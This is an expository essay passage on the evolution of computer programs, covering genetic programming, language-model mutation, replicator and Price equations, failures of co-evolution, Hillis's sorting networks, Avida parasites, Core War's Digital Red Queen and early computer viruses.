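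Both children are legal programs, because every branch produces a number and can go wherever a number is needed. Where a language has several types of data, the breeder can insert only branches of the right type, as *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) does. A legal program can still be useless, like 3 × 2. Crossover can also move a useful group of instructions as a unit, which addresses part of Minsky's complaint about credit.

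Koza and his colleagues later evolved electronic circuits that matched designs people had already patented. Others have used evolutionary methods to repair real programs, and Schulte and colleagues cite a systematic study of this approach on more than 100 bugs in open-source software. Larger programs have been much harder to evolve. Lehman, Jain and colleagues point out in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) that a researcher often has to choose in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution may use, and that random changes to code often alter its behaviour drastically.

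Evolved programs also tend to bloat, or grow without getting better. Adding 0 × (some large expression) to the successful child above would not affect its score, and almost any change inside the brackets would be harmless. A program padded this way is more likely to pass on its useful part intact.

Schulte and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put a sorting program through 250 successive harmless changes. Its average length and robustness rose together. When they rejected any variant longer than the original, robustness still rose a little, so padding did not fully explain the rise. Breeders commonly limit the size of trees to control bloat. In Avida, where extra instructions take time to copy, populations shed useless code if they had an easy way to change length, which lowered their robustness.

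### Language models as a source of changes

Lehman and colleagues replaced random mutation with a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model had learned from programmers' code changes on the website GitHub and the descriptions they wrote for them. Given a program and a short description such as "Small change to make_walker function", it proposed an edit.

To compare this with ordinary mutation, they took a function that returns the remainder when the sum of four bits is divided by two, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two. A single mutation had to fix them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could fix all five at once. A model that corrects one misnamed variable is likely to correct the others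 in the same edit, so its changes are not independent and the formula r^k does not apply.

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that built two-dimensional walking robots, using a language model to propose changes to the code. From one mediocre hand-written example, the process generated hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the model's training data included no such robots. Later systems, including AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also use language models to propose changes.

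The advantage over random edits has not always been so large. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared a model's edits to Java code with two kinds of standard edit. With two of the prompts, 292 and 230 of the model's edits passed all tests, compared with 166 and 91 for the standard edits. The standard edits produced more code that the computer could parse, and over 50% more distinct variants than the model did with the better of those prompts. Models have become much better at programming since then, so their edits probably pass more often now, but they are not necessarily more varied.

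Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested how much variety models produce when asked to change a program 300 times in a row. The programs controlled a simple agent on a grid. The researchers accepted every valid edit, with no selection, and counted how many different programs appeared. They also counted different structures, ignoring details such as whether a command was left or right. The table shows averages for random mutation and for one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, under four prompts.

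| Source of the changes | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of branches | about 270 | 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The model often ended up alternating between two programs. Most of the 50 prompts that Gurkan and colleagues tried led to this sort of repetition, and it was hard to predict which ones would not. The model used also affected the results. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one.

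These were small programs in an artificial language, and Gurkan and colleagues did not measure what the programs did, so the results may not carry over to larger systems. Selection might also stop a model from returning to the same few programs. But if the model keeps returning to them, edits that nearly always work are of limited use. Lehman and colleagues partly guarded against this with a selection procedure that deliberately preserved a variety of robot designs.

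Language models make it much easier to change programs without breaking them, but they also bring back a good deal of human design. Nobody planned the individual robots, and the programmers whose code trained the model were not thinking about robots. Still, so many of the edits worked because of those programmers' knowledge. The model does much of the job of Turing's experimenter, who did not have to wait for lucky mutations.

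Using language models to explain how capable AI could evolve is also circular, because a language model that can edit code is already a capable learning system, built by people. It could help explain how software keeps evolving once such models exist, but not how the first one could have evolved. A self-copying program would also have to carry a model with it or reach one over a network, and would then depend on it much as Tierra's parasites depended on their hosts' copying routines.

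A language like Tierra's also involves design, but of a weaker kind. Ray designed the language once, without any particular ability in mind, whereas a language model uses human programming knowledge in every change it makes.

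## Mathematical models of competing programs

Once a population contains working programs that differ, the effect of competition depends on which programs beat which. If a program that beats a rival also beats every program that rival beats, the best program spreads and average ability rises. If every program has some rival that beats it, the population can keep changing without getting better. Simple mathematical models show when to expect each outcome.

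### The replicator equation

The standard model divides a population into types and follows the share that each type makes up. If type i has share xᵢ and fitness fᵢ, and the average fitness of the whole population is f̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Fitness here is a type's growth rate. Types with above-average fitness gain share in the population, and those below average lose it. This rule is the replicator equation, which *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) calls the standard dynamic in evolutionary game theory. A type's fitness usually depends on which opponents it meets, and therefore on the other types' shares.

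The programming game Core War is an example in software. Two programs share a memory of 8,000 addresses and take turns executing one instruction each. A program loses when it reaches an illegal instruction, which the machine cannot execute. Coding Horror's *Core War* lists three classic strategies, nicknamed after rock, paper, scissors. A bomber (rock) writes illegal instructions throughout the memory. A replicator (paper) makes itself harder to kill by filling the memory with copies of itself. A scanner (scissors) looks for the enemy before attacking. Paper tends to beat rock, rock to beat scissors, and scissors to beat paper, though many real programs combine strategies.

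Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that programs meet opponents in proportion to their shares.

| Strategy | Share | Fitness | Change in share per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (bomber) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper (replicator) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Scissors (scanner) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

Rock, for instance, beats the 20% of opponents that are scissors and loses to the 30% that are paper, so its fitness is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The average fitness is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, because every win for one program is an equal loss for another.

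Paper therefore spreads at first. But as paper spreads, scissors does better, and the spread of scissors then favours rock. The product of the three shares, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, never changes, because each share's proportional growth rate equals its fitness and the three fitnesses always add up to zero. They add up to zero because each strategy adds as much to the fitness of the one that beats it as it takes from the one it beats. *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) treats this product as one of two quantities that the game conserves, the other being the sum of the shares.

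Equal shares would have a product of 1/27, or about 0.037, so this population never settles at equal shares. No strategy dies out either, because the product would then be zero. Each share swings between about 18% and 52% forever, without any program getting better at Core War.

The cycle repeats exactly only because the population in the model is infinite and changes continuously. Suppose instead that programs reproduce in separate generations and each share is multiplied by one plus its fitness. The shares become 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, and their product falls to 0.028. The product keeps falling, so the swings get wider. Boone and Piliouras describe the same widening in other step-by-step versions of the model, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that chance has a similar effect in finite populations. If rock dies out, scissors eliminate paper and the cycle ends with a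 single strategy.

Small changes to fitness also affect the cycles. A formula in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) implies that a bonus for rare types pulls the population towards equal shares, while a penalty pushes it away. Real programs therefore probably won't cycle as neatly as the equation predicts, but neither chance nor a bonus for rarity makes any of them more capable.

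Even in the idealised model, the mixture of types in a larger game may not repeat exactly. Boone and Piliouras proved that almost every population repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting mixture if some mixture of all the types exists in which they do equally well. If no such mixture exists, some types die out.

### Contests of pure skill

Suppose each program has a skill level, and its payoff is its own skill minus its opponent's. Half the population has skill 1 and half has skill 3, so the mean is 2. The weaker programs lose by 2 points in half their contests and draw the rest, which gives them a fitness of −1. The stronger programs have a fitness of 1.

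An equation published by George Price in 1970 applies to any measurable trait in a population. For skill, in continuous time, it becomes

rate of change of mean skill = Cov(skill, fitness) + average rate of change of skill through copying

The first term is the covariance, which measures how much skill and fitness rise together. It is the average, over all programs, of each program's difference from the mean skill multiplied by its difference from the mean fitness. Here both differences are −1 for the weaker programs and 1 for the stronger ones, so the covariance is 1. If copying is exact, the second term is zero, and mean skill initially rises at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

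In a contest of this kind, a program's fitness is always its skill minus the mean. The covariance therefore equals the variance, the average squared distance from the mean skill. Mean skill rises at a rate equal to the variance, which shrinks as the mean rises. After one unit of time, the stronger programs make up 88% of the population, mean skill is 2.76 and the variance is 0.42. After two, the figures are 98%, 2.96 and 0.07. The mean approaches 3 but never passes it, because selection only spreads programs that already exist.

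Copying errors can supply new variation, but most are harmful, which makes the second term of Price's equation negative. If errors reduce skill by an average of 0.2 per unit of time, mean skill rises only while the variance in skill is above 0.2.

### Games that mix skill and cycles

Most real contests are partly cyclic and partly a matter of skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a skill part and a cyclic part. In a symmetric game, both sides choose from the same set of programs, and in a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A program's skill is its average result against the whole set. The skill part of a contest is the difference between the two programs' skills, and the cyclic part is the rest of the result.

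For example, suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Counting 0 for each program against itself, A's skill is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. On skill alone, A would beat B by 1 and C by 2, and B would beat C by 1. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3 points.

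Under the replicator equation, these programs cycle forever, although A has the most skill. Over a full cycle, A and C each average four-ninths of the population and B averages one-ninth, so the population's mean skill averages zero. But if the stakes of the cyclic part were 1 point instead of 3, A would beat both of the others and take over. If the cyclic part is large enough, competition can therefore fail to raise skill even when skill affects payoffs.

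Skill in this sense also depends on the opponents. Adding two more copies of C raises B's skill to 1.6 and lowers A's to 0.2, so B becomes the most skilled program even though no program has changed. A program that gains skill is getting better at beating a particular set of rivals, which may have little to do with general intelligence.

The two parts also explain why self-play, in which a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, works in some games and stalls in others. In a game of pure skill, a version that beats its predecessor also beats every earlier version, but in a cyclic game it may lose to the one two versions back. *A-PSRO* (2023) repeats a comparison of real games to a spinning top, with one dimension for skill and another for cycles, and adds that learning methods often get stuck in the cycles.

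Cycles do not always prevent progress. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed a competitor described by two numbers. A small random change produces a challenger, which replaces the competitor if it wins. They proved that if the average of all the winning changes is not zero, the competitor moves in the direction of that average at a steady average speed, even in some games that contain cycles. If the average is zero, the competitor wanders at random.

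Exact cancellation should be rare, which is fairly encouraging. But Funes and Pujals describe a "deceiving" game, in which each version beats the one before it while becoming more likely to lose to the original. Their proof also assumes that the same changes win wherever the competitor is, which may not hold for real programs.

### How co-evolution fails

Funes and Pujals built on the number games that Watson and Pollack (2001) introduced in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* to study the failures of co-evolution. Competitors in these games are numbers, so an observer can see whether they are improving, but selection depends only on who beats whom. In the simplest game, the higher number wins.

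Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, simulated two competing populations of 25. Each competitor was a string of 100 bits, all starting at 0, and its value was the number of 1s. Each generation, it played five members of the other population. When mutations wrote 0s and 1s equally often, both populations reached the maximum of 100, whereas mutation without selection would have taken them to about 50.

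The researchers then gave one population an advantage, so that 75% of its mutations wrote a 1, compared with 25% in the other population. Both reached about 50 by generation 150. After that, every member of the favoured population beat every member of the other, so all the winners had a perfect score and all the losers had zero. Because scores no longer differed within either population, selection had no effect, and the populations drifted to 75 and 25, the levels that mutation alone would produce.

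This failure is called disengagement, and its effects begin before contests become completely one-sided. In the formula behind chess ratings, a player with an advantage of d, in suitable units, wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Increasing the advantage from 0 to 1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise point out that training against much weaker opponents provides almost no signal to learn from.

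Populations can also fail while their contests remain close. One such failure is cycling, in which strategies replace one another in a loop. Watson and Pollack built a game with this problem. Each competitor has several numbers, and two competitors are compared on the number where they are closest, with the higher value winning. With two numbers each, (1, 1) beats (0, 3) on the first number, (0, 3) beats (3, 2) on the second, and (3, 2) beats (1, 1) on the second. Raising every number would still be an improvement overall, but in *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a lecture on these experiments, Noble reports that competition in this game could push the numbers down.

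Another game compared competitors on whichever of ten numbers differed most. The competitors specialised in a few numbers at a time, and none became good at all ten. Bucci and Pollack, in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution*, found that such over-specialisation can do more harm than cyclic payoffs. They also proved that a large class of co-evolution problems closely resembles the number games, so these failures are not limited to those games.

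*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) defines forgetting as a population's loss of the ability to beat an opponent it could once beat. A defence brings no benefit once the attack it blocks has disappeared, so mutations can destroy it without reducing fitness until the attack returns. Forgetting can happen even when there is no cycle in the payoffs.

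In mediocre stability, the populations settle into an arrangement that no small change improves for either side, although both could be much better. Two populations of Pong players might do this if missing the ball were fatal to both players. They could keep an easy rally going forever, as Schmidgall and Hays's networks did against a fixed program, and any player that tried a harder shot would risk its survival.

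### Keeping the competition useful

One remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents. In the hall of fame scheme, the experimenter stores the best member of each generation and tests later competitors against these stored members as well as their contemporaries. Competitors that can no longer beat old opponents then score worse, which breaks many cycles. In *Digital Red Queen*, for instance, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of three-way cycles among Core War programs by 77% by testing new programs against up to ten past champions instead of one. The archive grows every generation, so some later methods prune it.

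An archive doesn't help if the game has no skill component. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every strategy scores zero against an archive with equal numbers of each move. Funes and Pujals proved something similar about games in which the changes that produce wins cancel out. In these games, the lineage still wanders at random even if each new competitor must beat several of its predecessors.

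Diversity is another remedy. Researchers can place competitors on a grid where they meet only their neighbours, or keep several populations apart, so that different strategies survive in different places. Balduzzi and colleagues trained each of their best strategies against the rivals it already beat or tied with, because correcting every weakness would make the strategies more alike. Training rock to withstand paper, for example, would make it more like scissors. Their method did better than ordinary self-play in two resource-allocation games with strong cycles.

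Disengagement calls for graded opponents, which are neither too weak nor too strong. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a method called reduced virulence, which at its strongest setting gives an opponent that wins a fraction x of its contests a fitness of

4x(1 − x)

An opponent that wins half its contests gets the maximum fitness of 1, one that wins 80% gets 0.64, and one that always wins gets 0. Colombano, Lohn and Stassinopoulos similarly reward problems only if their difficulty matches the current ability of the programs trying to solve them.

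Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's method replaces some of the strongest members of the leading population with its weakest, and does the reverse in the trailing population. They compared it with a self-adjusting form of reduced virulence under 50 combinations of mutation bias. Their method prevented disengagement in every trial for 38 combinations, while the other did so for 12. Yet each method reached the maximum score in every trial for only 18 combinations, so close competition is evidently not enough when most mutations make a competitor worse.

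These remedies rely on an experimenter to store old champions, separate populations or penalise competitors that win too often. Under natural selection, a program that always won would normally spread, though there may be partial substitutes for the experimenter. Noble points out that a parasite that kills off its hosts has nothing left to live on, and Tierra's parasites did decline when their hosts became scarce. Old programs running on neglected machines might serve as an archive, and poorly connected networks might preserve variety. These substitutes are plausible, but they would arise only by accident, so there is no reason to expect them when a population needs them.

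### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species must keep evolving just to hold its place, because its competitors and enemies are evolving too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay where she is. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as continual adaptation that preserves an organism's relative fitness without giving it an advantage.

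The hypothesis implies that programs under this pressure keep changing, but not that they become more capable. Their scores against current opponents don't show whether they do. Average fitness was zero throughout both the contest of pure skill, where mean skill rose from 2 towards 3, and rock-paper-scissors, where nothing improved. A line of programs can even beat its rivals in every generation and still end up where it began.

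Watson and Pollack distinguish performance against current opponents, which they call perceived performance, from performance on an external measure. Their number games have an obvious external measure, but most contests between programs do not. In those contests, researchers can save past generations and play them against one another. If later generations increasingly beat earlier ones, the population is probably in an arms race, while a population that keeps losing to its distant ancestors may be cycling through the same strategies or losing earlier abilities.

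Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that saving only the best member of each generation, as many researchers do, misses common failures. They save every member and compare the newest population with the oldest saved one by testing both against all the saved opponents. For two populations of 25 over 1,000 generations, playing every member against every opponent takes 625 million contests, though saving only every tenth generation reduces this to about 6 million. Even a clear improvement shows only that the programs have become better at this contest.

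### Where new strategies come from

All these models leave out how a new strategy arises. In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so a population that starts with only rock and scissors never gains paper. Price's equation has a term for changes during copying, but the modeller has to supply its value. Balduzzi and colleagues assume an "oracle", a procedure that finds a better opponent whenever one exists, and leave open whether it works by evolution or another method.

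The number games include mutation, but unusually, any change to a number produces another working competitor. Even so, improvements become scarce. In Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's game, changing any of the 100 bits can provide an improvement at the start, but a competitor with 99 ones can improve at only one position, and at 100 no further improvement is possible. Real programs are harder to improve because random changes often break them.

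The models also leave out learning, because each program keeps the same strategy for life, and they usually reduce its environment to a table of payoffs. Nothing in such a table would favour a program that could work out how to beat an unfamiliar opponent. A modeller could add a type of program that learns, but that would assume the ability whose origin needs explaining.

Even if skill plays a large part in competition and opponents stay evenly matched, ability rises only as fast as useful new programs appear. Kumar and colleagues note that their method could run on purely random mutations of Core War code. But because so few possible programs work, they consider some prior knowledge of where to look crucial for a practical search, and they used a language model to supply it.

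## Experiments in which programs evolved against each other

In several experiments, co-evolving programs got better at something researchers could measure separately from winning. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used co-evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list in order by comparing pairs of positions in a fixed sequence and swapping the two numbers if they are in the wrong order. For three numbers, it is enough to compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3.

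The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. In 1962, the best known network for 16 numbers used 65, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced this to 63, then 62, and in 1969 to 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

Hillis first evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid without opponents. Each genome held two versions of 60 comparisons. If the two versions of a comparison matched, the network included it once, and if they differed, it included both, so a network had between 60 and 120 comparisons. Each network's score was the share of sample lists it sorted correctly. The better half bred with near neighbours, with some mutation. The best network this produced had 65 comparisons.

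Populations tended to stop improving after a few hundred generations, because further progress required changes that at first made the networks worse. The tests also became so easy that they no longer separated the better networks from the rest.

Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network in the same grid position failed to sort. The parasites also bred and mutated. When a flawed network became common, tests that exposed its flaw also became more common, which removed the network's advantage. The populations did not get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than the human record.

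This improvement extends beyond the contest. Anyone can check it without knowing which parasites the network faced, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any list of 16 numbers. Hillis gave evolution a head start by filling in about half the design, the 32 comparisons with which most of the best known networks begin, but that doesn't explain why the runs with parasites did better.

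It is less clear that co-evolution made the difference. Hillis reported that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gave figures only for the best networks. Runs with parasites also needed fewer tests per network, so they could continue for more generations. He tried changing the tests over time or across the grid without evolving them, but didn't give the results, so perhaps any changing set of tests would have helped. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), a later study of sorting networks, suggests that less damaging parasites can work better. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a current descendant of the idea, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves an AI agent together with the evaluator that scores it.

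In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that competed for a cube in a simulated physical world. A creature's genome determined both its body and the network that controlled its movements. Sims scored each creature by how close it was to the cube after eight seconds, compared with its opponent. Some creatures pushed their opponents away, while others covered the cube or knocked it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. The scores only compared creatures with their opponents, so Sims had to judge progress by eye. Most of the creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponents did.

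### Hosts and parasites in Avida

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues ran the controls that Hillis's experiment lacked. They used Avida but, unlike Lenski and colleagues, did not give larger rewards for harder functions. A host program could get the resources it needed by performing any of nine functions. Every population started with a host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest.

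The parasites were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host if the two had at least one function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. Hosts and parasites both passed on their code with random mutations. The researchers measured a host's complexity by the smallest number of NAND operations that its hardest function required. This number ranged from one for NOT to five for EQU.

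The logic function EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Hosts without parasites also became slightly more complex, but probably by chance. They started at the minimum complexity, and any host that lost its only function could not reproduce, so random change could only make them more complex.

An arms race doesn't fit the rules as an explanation, because hard functions gave hosts no special protection. A host that performs only NOT is safe from a parasite that performs only EQU, just as an EQU host is safe from a NOT parasite. The two populations could have cycled through easy functions. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, likewise caution that co-evolution between predators and prey does not inevitably make traits more extreme or complex.

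Zaman and colleagues found a better explanation, which was that individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including some that most hosts had abandoned. A host that returned to an old function could therefore still be infected. To escape, it needed a function that few parasites performed, and hosts soon ran out of easy ones. The parasites had the same effect as an archive of past opponents, although nobody had set one up.

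Four further treatments tested this explanation. Hosts in all of them ended up less complex than under full co-evolution.

| Treatment | What the hosts faced | Complexity compared with hosts that never had parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | Co-evolving parasites for the first half of the run, then none | Higher |
| Frozen | A fixed mixture of parasites from halfway through an earlier run | Higher |
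| Replayed | Parasites that changed as they had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Higher |
| Challenge | One parasite at a time, alternating with one resistant host | No detectable difference |

When the challenge treatment removed the variety within each population, the effect of the parasites disappeared. The frozen treatment shows that a varied set of opponents helps even if it never changes, though less than opponents that respond to the hosts. The replayed treatment seems to show that change alone is not enough either, but this evidence is weaker because many populations lost their parasites, and their hosts were then no longer under selection to remain complex. The parasites died out in 30 populations in the replayed treatment, compared with 12 under full co-evolution and three in the frozen treatment.

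The researchers also tried every possible single mutation in the most common host of each population. Mutations that switched a host directly from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. This was partly because those hosts performed harder functions, but a difference remained between hosts with identical functions. Competition can therefore make mutation more likely to produce useful variants, as well as selecting among them, an effect the simple mathematical models leave out.

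However, complexity did not rise indefinitely. In another set of runs, the hosts started with only EQU. Their complexity fell quickly as they escaped the parasites by switching to easier functions, then settled at about the level that hosts starting from NOT had reached. The parasites pushed hosts away from whatever was common, which kept average complexity fairly high.

It is also debatable whether the hosts became more capable. Most of them performed only one function, because each additional function gave parasites another way to infect them. A host that evolved EQU had usually lost NOT, whereas the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced could at one point perform all nine functions. Zaman's hosts became more complicated, but they didn't accumulate abilities. Nobody scored them for complexity, so selection was more natural here than in Hillis's experiment. However, people still chose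 the nine functions and made infection depend on them.

### Core War and Digital Red Queen

Digital Red Queen (Kumar and colleagues at Sakana AI and MIT, January 2026) used the game Core War to test whether competition produces programs that can beat unfamiliar opponents. The game's memory is circular, so the last address leads back to the first, and a program can overwrite any part of it, including its own code.

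Dwarf, an example in the Corewar Guide's *Warriors*, has only four instructions. The first adds 4 to a number stored in the fourth. The second copies the fourth, which is illegal to execute, to the address that this number indicates. The third jumps back to the first. Dwarf therefore writes an illegal instruction into every fourth address. In a memory of 8,000 addresses, a multiple of four, it eventually reaches its own code but overwrites only the fourth instruction, which it never executes.

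A program can also split into several processes, each executing a different part of the code. They share the program's turns, so splitting doesn't make it faster, but the program loses only when its last process dies. Kumar and colleagues allowed up to 8,000 processes and limited the original code to 100 instructions. They ended each battle after 80,000 steps and averaged the results of 20 battles with random starting positions.

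Digital Red Queen starts with one program, which in the main experiment was written by a person. In the first round, a language model tries to produce a program that beats it. The winner becomes the champion, and in the next round the model tries to produce a program that does well against both the original and the champion. Each later round adds another champion to the opponents. The old champions never change, so the method evolves a single lineage rather than two populations that adapt to each other. The earlier *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) kept a separate archive for each side, such as pursuers and evaders, and updated both.

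Each round is an evolutionary search. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, changes existing programs, and an archive sorts the resulting programs into divisions by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A program competes for its place only with others in its division, so an unusual program can survive long enough to lead to something better, even if a more common type beats it. When Kumar and colleagues put every program in one division, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

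They also wrote the scoring rule, which spreads two points evenly over the time allowed for a battle between two programs. The programs still alive at any moment share the points for that moment. If one kills the other a quarter of the way through, each earns 0.25 up to then and the survivor earns the remaining 1.5, for final scores of 1.75 and 0.25. If both survive to the end, each gets 1. A program therefore does best by killing its opponent early.

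### Fixed opponents and changing ones

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 search steps per opponent. A program written by the language model without evolution beat 1.7% of the 294 on average. Choosing the best of eight attempts produced a set that together beat 22.1%. The evolved programs together beat 89.1%, and beat or tied 96.3%.

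The last two figures overstate how well individual evolved programs performed. They count a human-written program as beaten if any evolved program beat it, and the search had produced a specialist against each one. Most evolved programs had learned to beat one opponent and little else, and on average each beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written programs.

In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran Digital Red Queen for many rounds from 96 different starting programs. They tested the champions against 317 human-written programs and measured each champion's generality, meaning the share of those programs it beat or tied. Average generality increased over the rounds, even though the search did not select for results against this test set. One champion beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied another 4%, but it isn't typical, because the researchers chose it as an example of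 a strong program.

This is good evidence that the programs improved at more than beating recent rivals. Keeping past champions as opponents removed most of the cycles, but not all. Generality also rose when each new program had to beat only the latest champion, where cycles were most common, so the cycles did not stop skill from rising.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing opponents. A run of many rounds has far more search steps than a run of one round, and each round starts with the previous champions. More opponents also make specialising harder, whether or not those opponents evolved. A fairer test would give the same number of steps to a search against a fixed but varied group of opponents, much like the frozen parasites in Avida. Those parasites produced part of the benefit in Avida, and a fixed group might do the same here.

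### Different code, similar behaviour

The champions of separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described a champion's behaviour by its scores against each of the human-written programs. These scores differed less between runs as the rounds went on, although the runs had started from different programs. The source code stayed about as different as before. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution in animals, such as the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

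The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs. Complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, according to the curve the researchers fitted. Improvement alone would also produce some convergence, because two programs that beat nearly all the same opponents must have similar lists of scores, even if they win in completely different ways. So the result doesn't necessarily mean that Core War has one best strategy.

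Changes within each run also became smaller over time, partly because the task changed less. A new champion makes up half the opponents in the second round but only a tenth of them in the tenth round. The slowdown doesn't prove that the programs had reached a limit, but it is hardly a sign of open-ended evolution either.

The programs that did best started many processes and used relatively little memory. Among programs with few processes, those that spread across more of the memory did better. One champion combined copying itself with bombing. The programs did get better at playing Core War against unfamiliar opponents, but Kumar and colleagues did not test them on anything else, and the ability to survive in this memory has no obvious other use.

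### What the language model contributed

The language model did not start out as a good Core War player, since the programs it wrote without evolution beat almost no opponents. Larger models brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. But the model was helped by its instructions, which included a full description of Redcode (the game's programming language), the rules of the game and several standard programs, and by its ability to make several coordinated changes at once.

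Earlier attempts to evolve Core War programs show some of what is possible without a language model. Andersen (2001), in *The Garden*, used random mutation and recombination on populations of up to about a thousand programs. He describes the Wilkies benchmark, in which a program fights 100 battles against each of 12 human-written programs. It earns three points for a win and one for a draw, and its score is the average across the 12 opponents, with a maximum of 300. Most decent human-written programs scored over 100, but no evolved program had done so by then.

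Most evolved programs in that period either bombed blindly or copied themselves, because these strategies need little coordination between parts of the code. In one of Andersen's programs, only three of the ten instructions mattered. He compared it with Rave, a strong human-written scanner, and thought evolution would probably shorten his program's bombing loop but not discover anything like Rave's search.

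Random mutation did better later, particularly with short programs. *Evolutionary Programming to Optimize an Assembly Program* reports an evolved program that won 38% of its battles against a common type of human-written program and tied 29%. According to corewar.info, an evolver called RedRace produced the first evolved program to win a tournament. *CoreWar Nano*, the smallest version of the game, limits programs to five instructions. In one ranking for it, programs from another evolver took first and third place.

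A blind search can try a reasonable share of the useful combinations with five instructions but not with 100, where a language model should help most. But Kumar and colleagues did not report scores on the Wilkies benchmark, or results from a version of Digital Red Queen that used random mutation with the same opponents and number of steps. Selection turned a model that could barely play into a source of fairly strong programs, but it is unknown how strong the programs would have become with random changes.

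## Malware and its defences

The largest contest between programs has taken place outside the laboratory, where malware writers and antivirus companies have fought each other for some four decades. *Darwin inside the machines* reports that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. No experimenter scores these programs; malware becomes more common when it evades antivirus programs and spreads. Malware is therefore an obvious place to check whether competition between programs can produce capable software without a designer.

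### Viruses as artificial life

A computer virus copies itself into other programs and runs when they run, whereas a worm is a complete program that travels from machine to machine over a network. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) asked whether computer viruses are alive, comparing them with a published list of nine properties of life, including self-reproduction, metabolism, growth and the ability to evolve.

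Viruses had several of these properties. Their code stored a description of themselves, as DNA does for an organism, and the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. Some viruses also behaved a little like animals. DenZuk overwrote copies of an older virus, Brain, wherever it found them, and other viruses marked the systems they had infected so that copies of the same virus would not infect them again.

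Spafford objected that a computer virus does not reproduce itself, because the computer does the copying. He compared it to the blueprint for a photocopier, which doesn't reproduce itself even though someone could use it to build a machine that copies the blueprint. That may be a good reason not to call viruses alive, but it doesn't affect whether they can evolve. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's test tubes evolved even though they relied on an enzyme to copy them.

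The more serious problem was that the viruses did not change by themselves. Some had over a dozen known variants, a few differing by only two or three instructions, but programmers had made the changes. The closest to an exception was a Macintosh virus with two strains that combined to produce new forms, most of which could not reproduce. Spafford concluded that programmers were the only source of change. Tierra's parasites evolved without a programmer writing them, but DenZuk attacked Brain because someone had programmed it to.

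He thought that a programmer could conceivably write a virus that evolved, but expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. Viruses at the time typically took up 200 to 4,000 bytes. He doubted that enough computers could run a virus that large for it to evolve.

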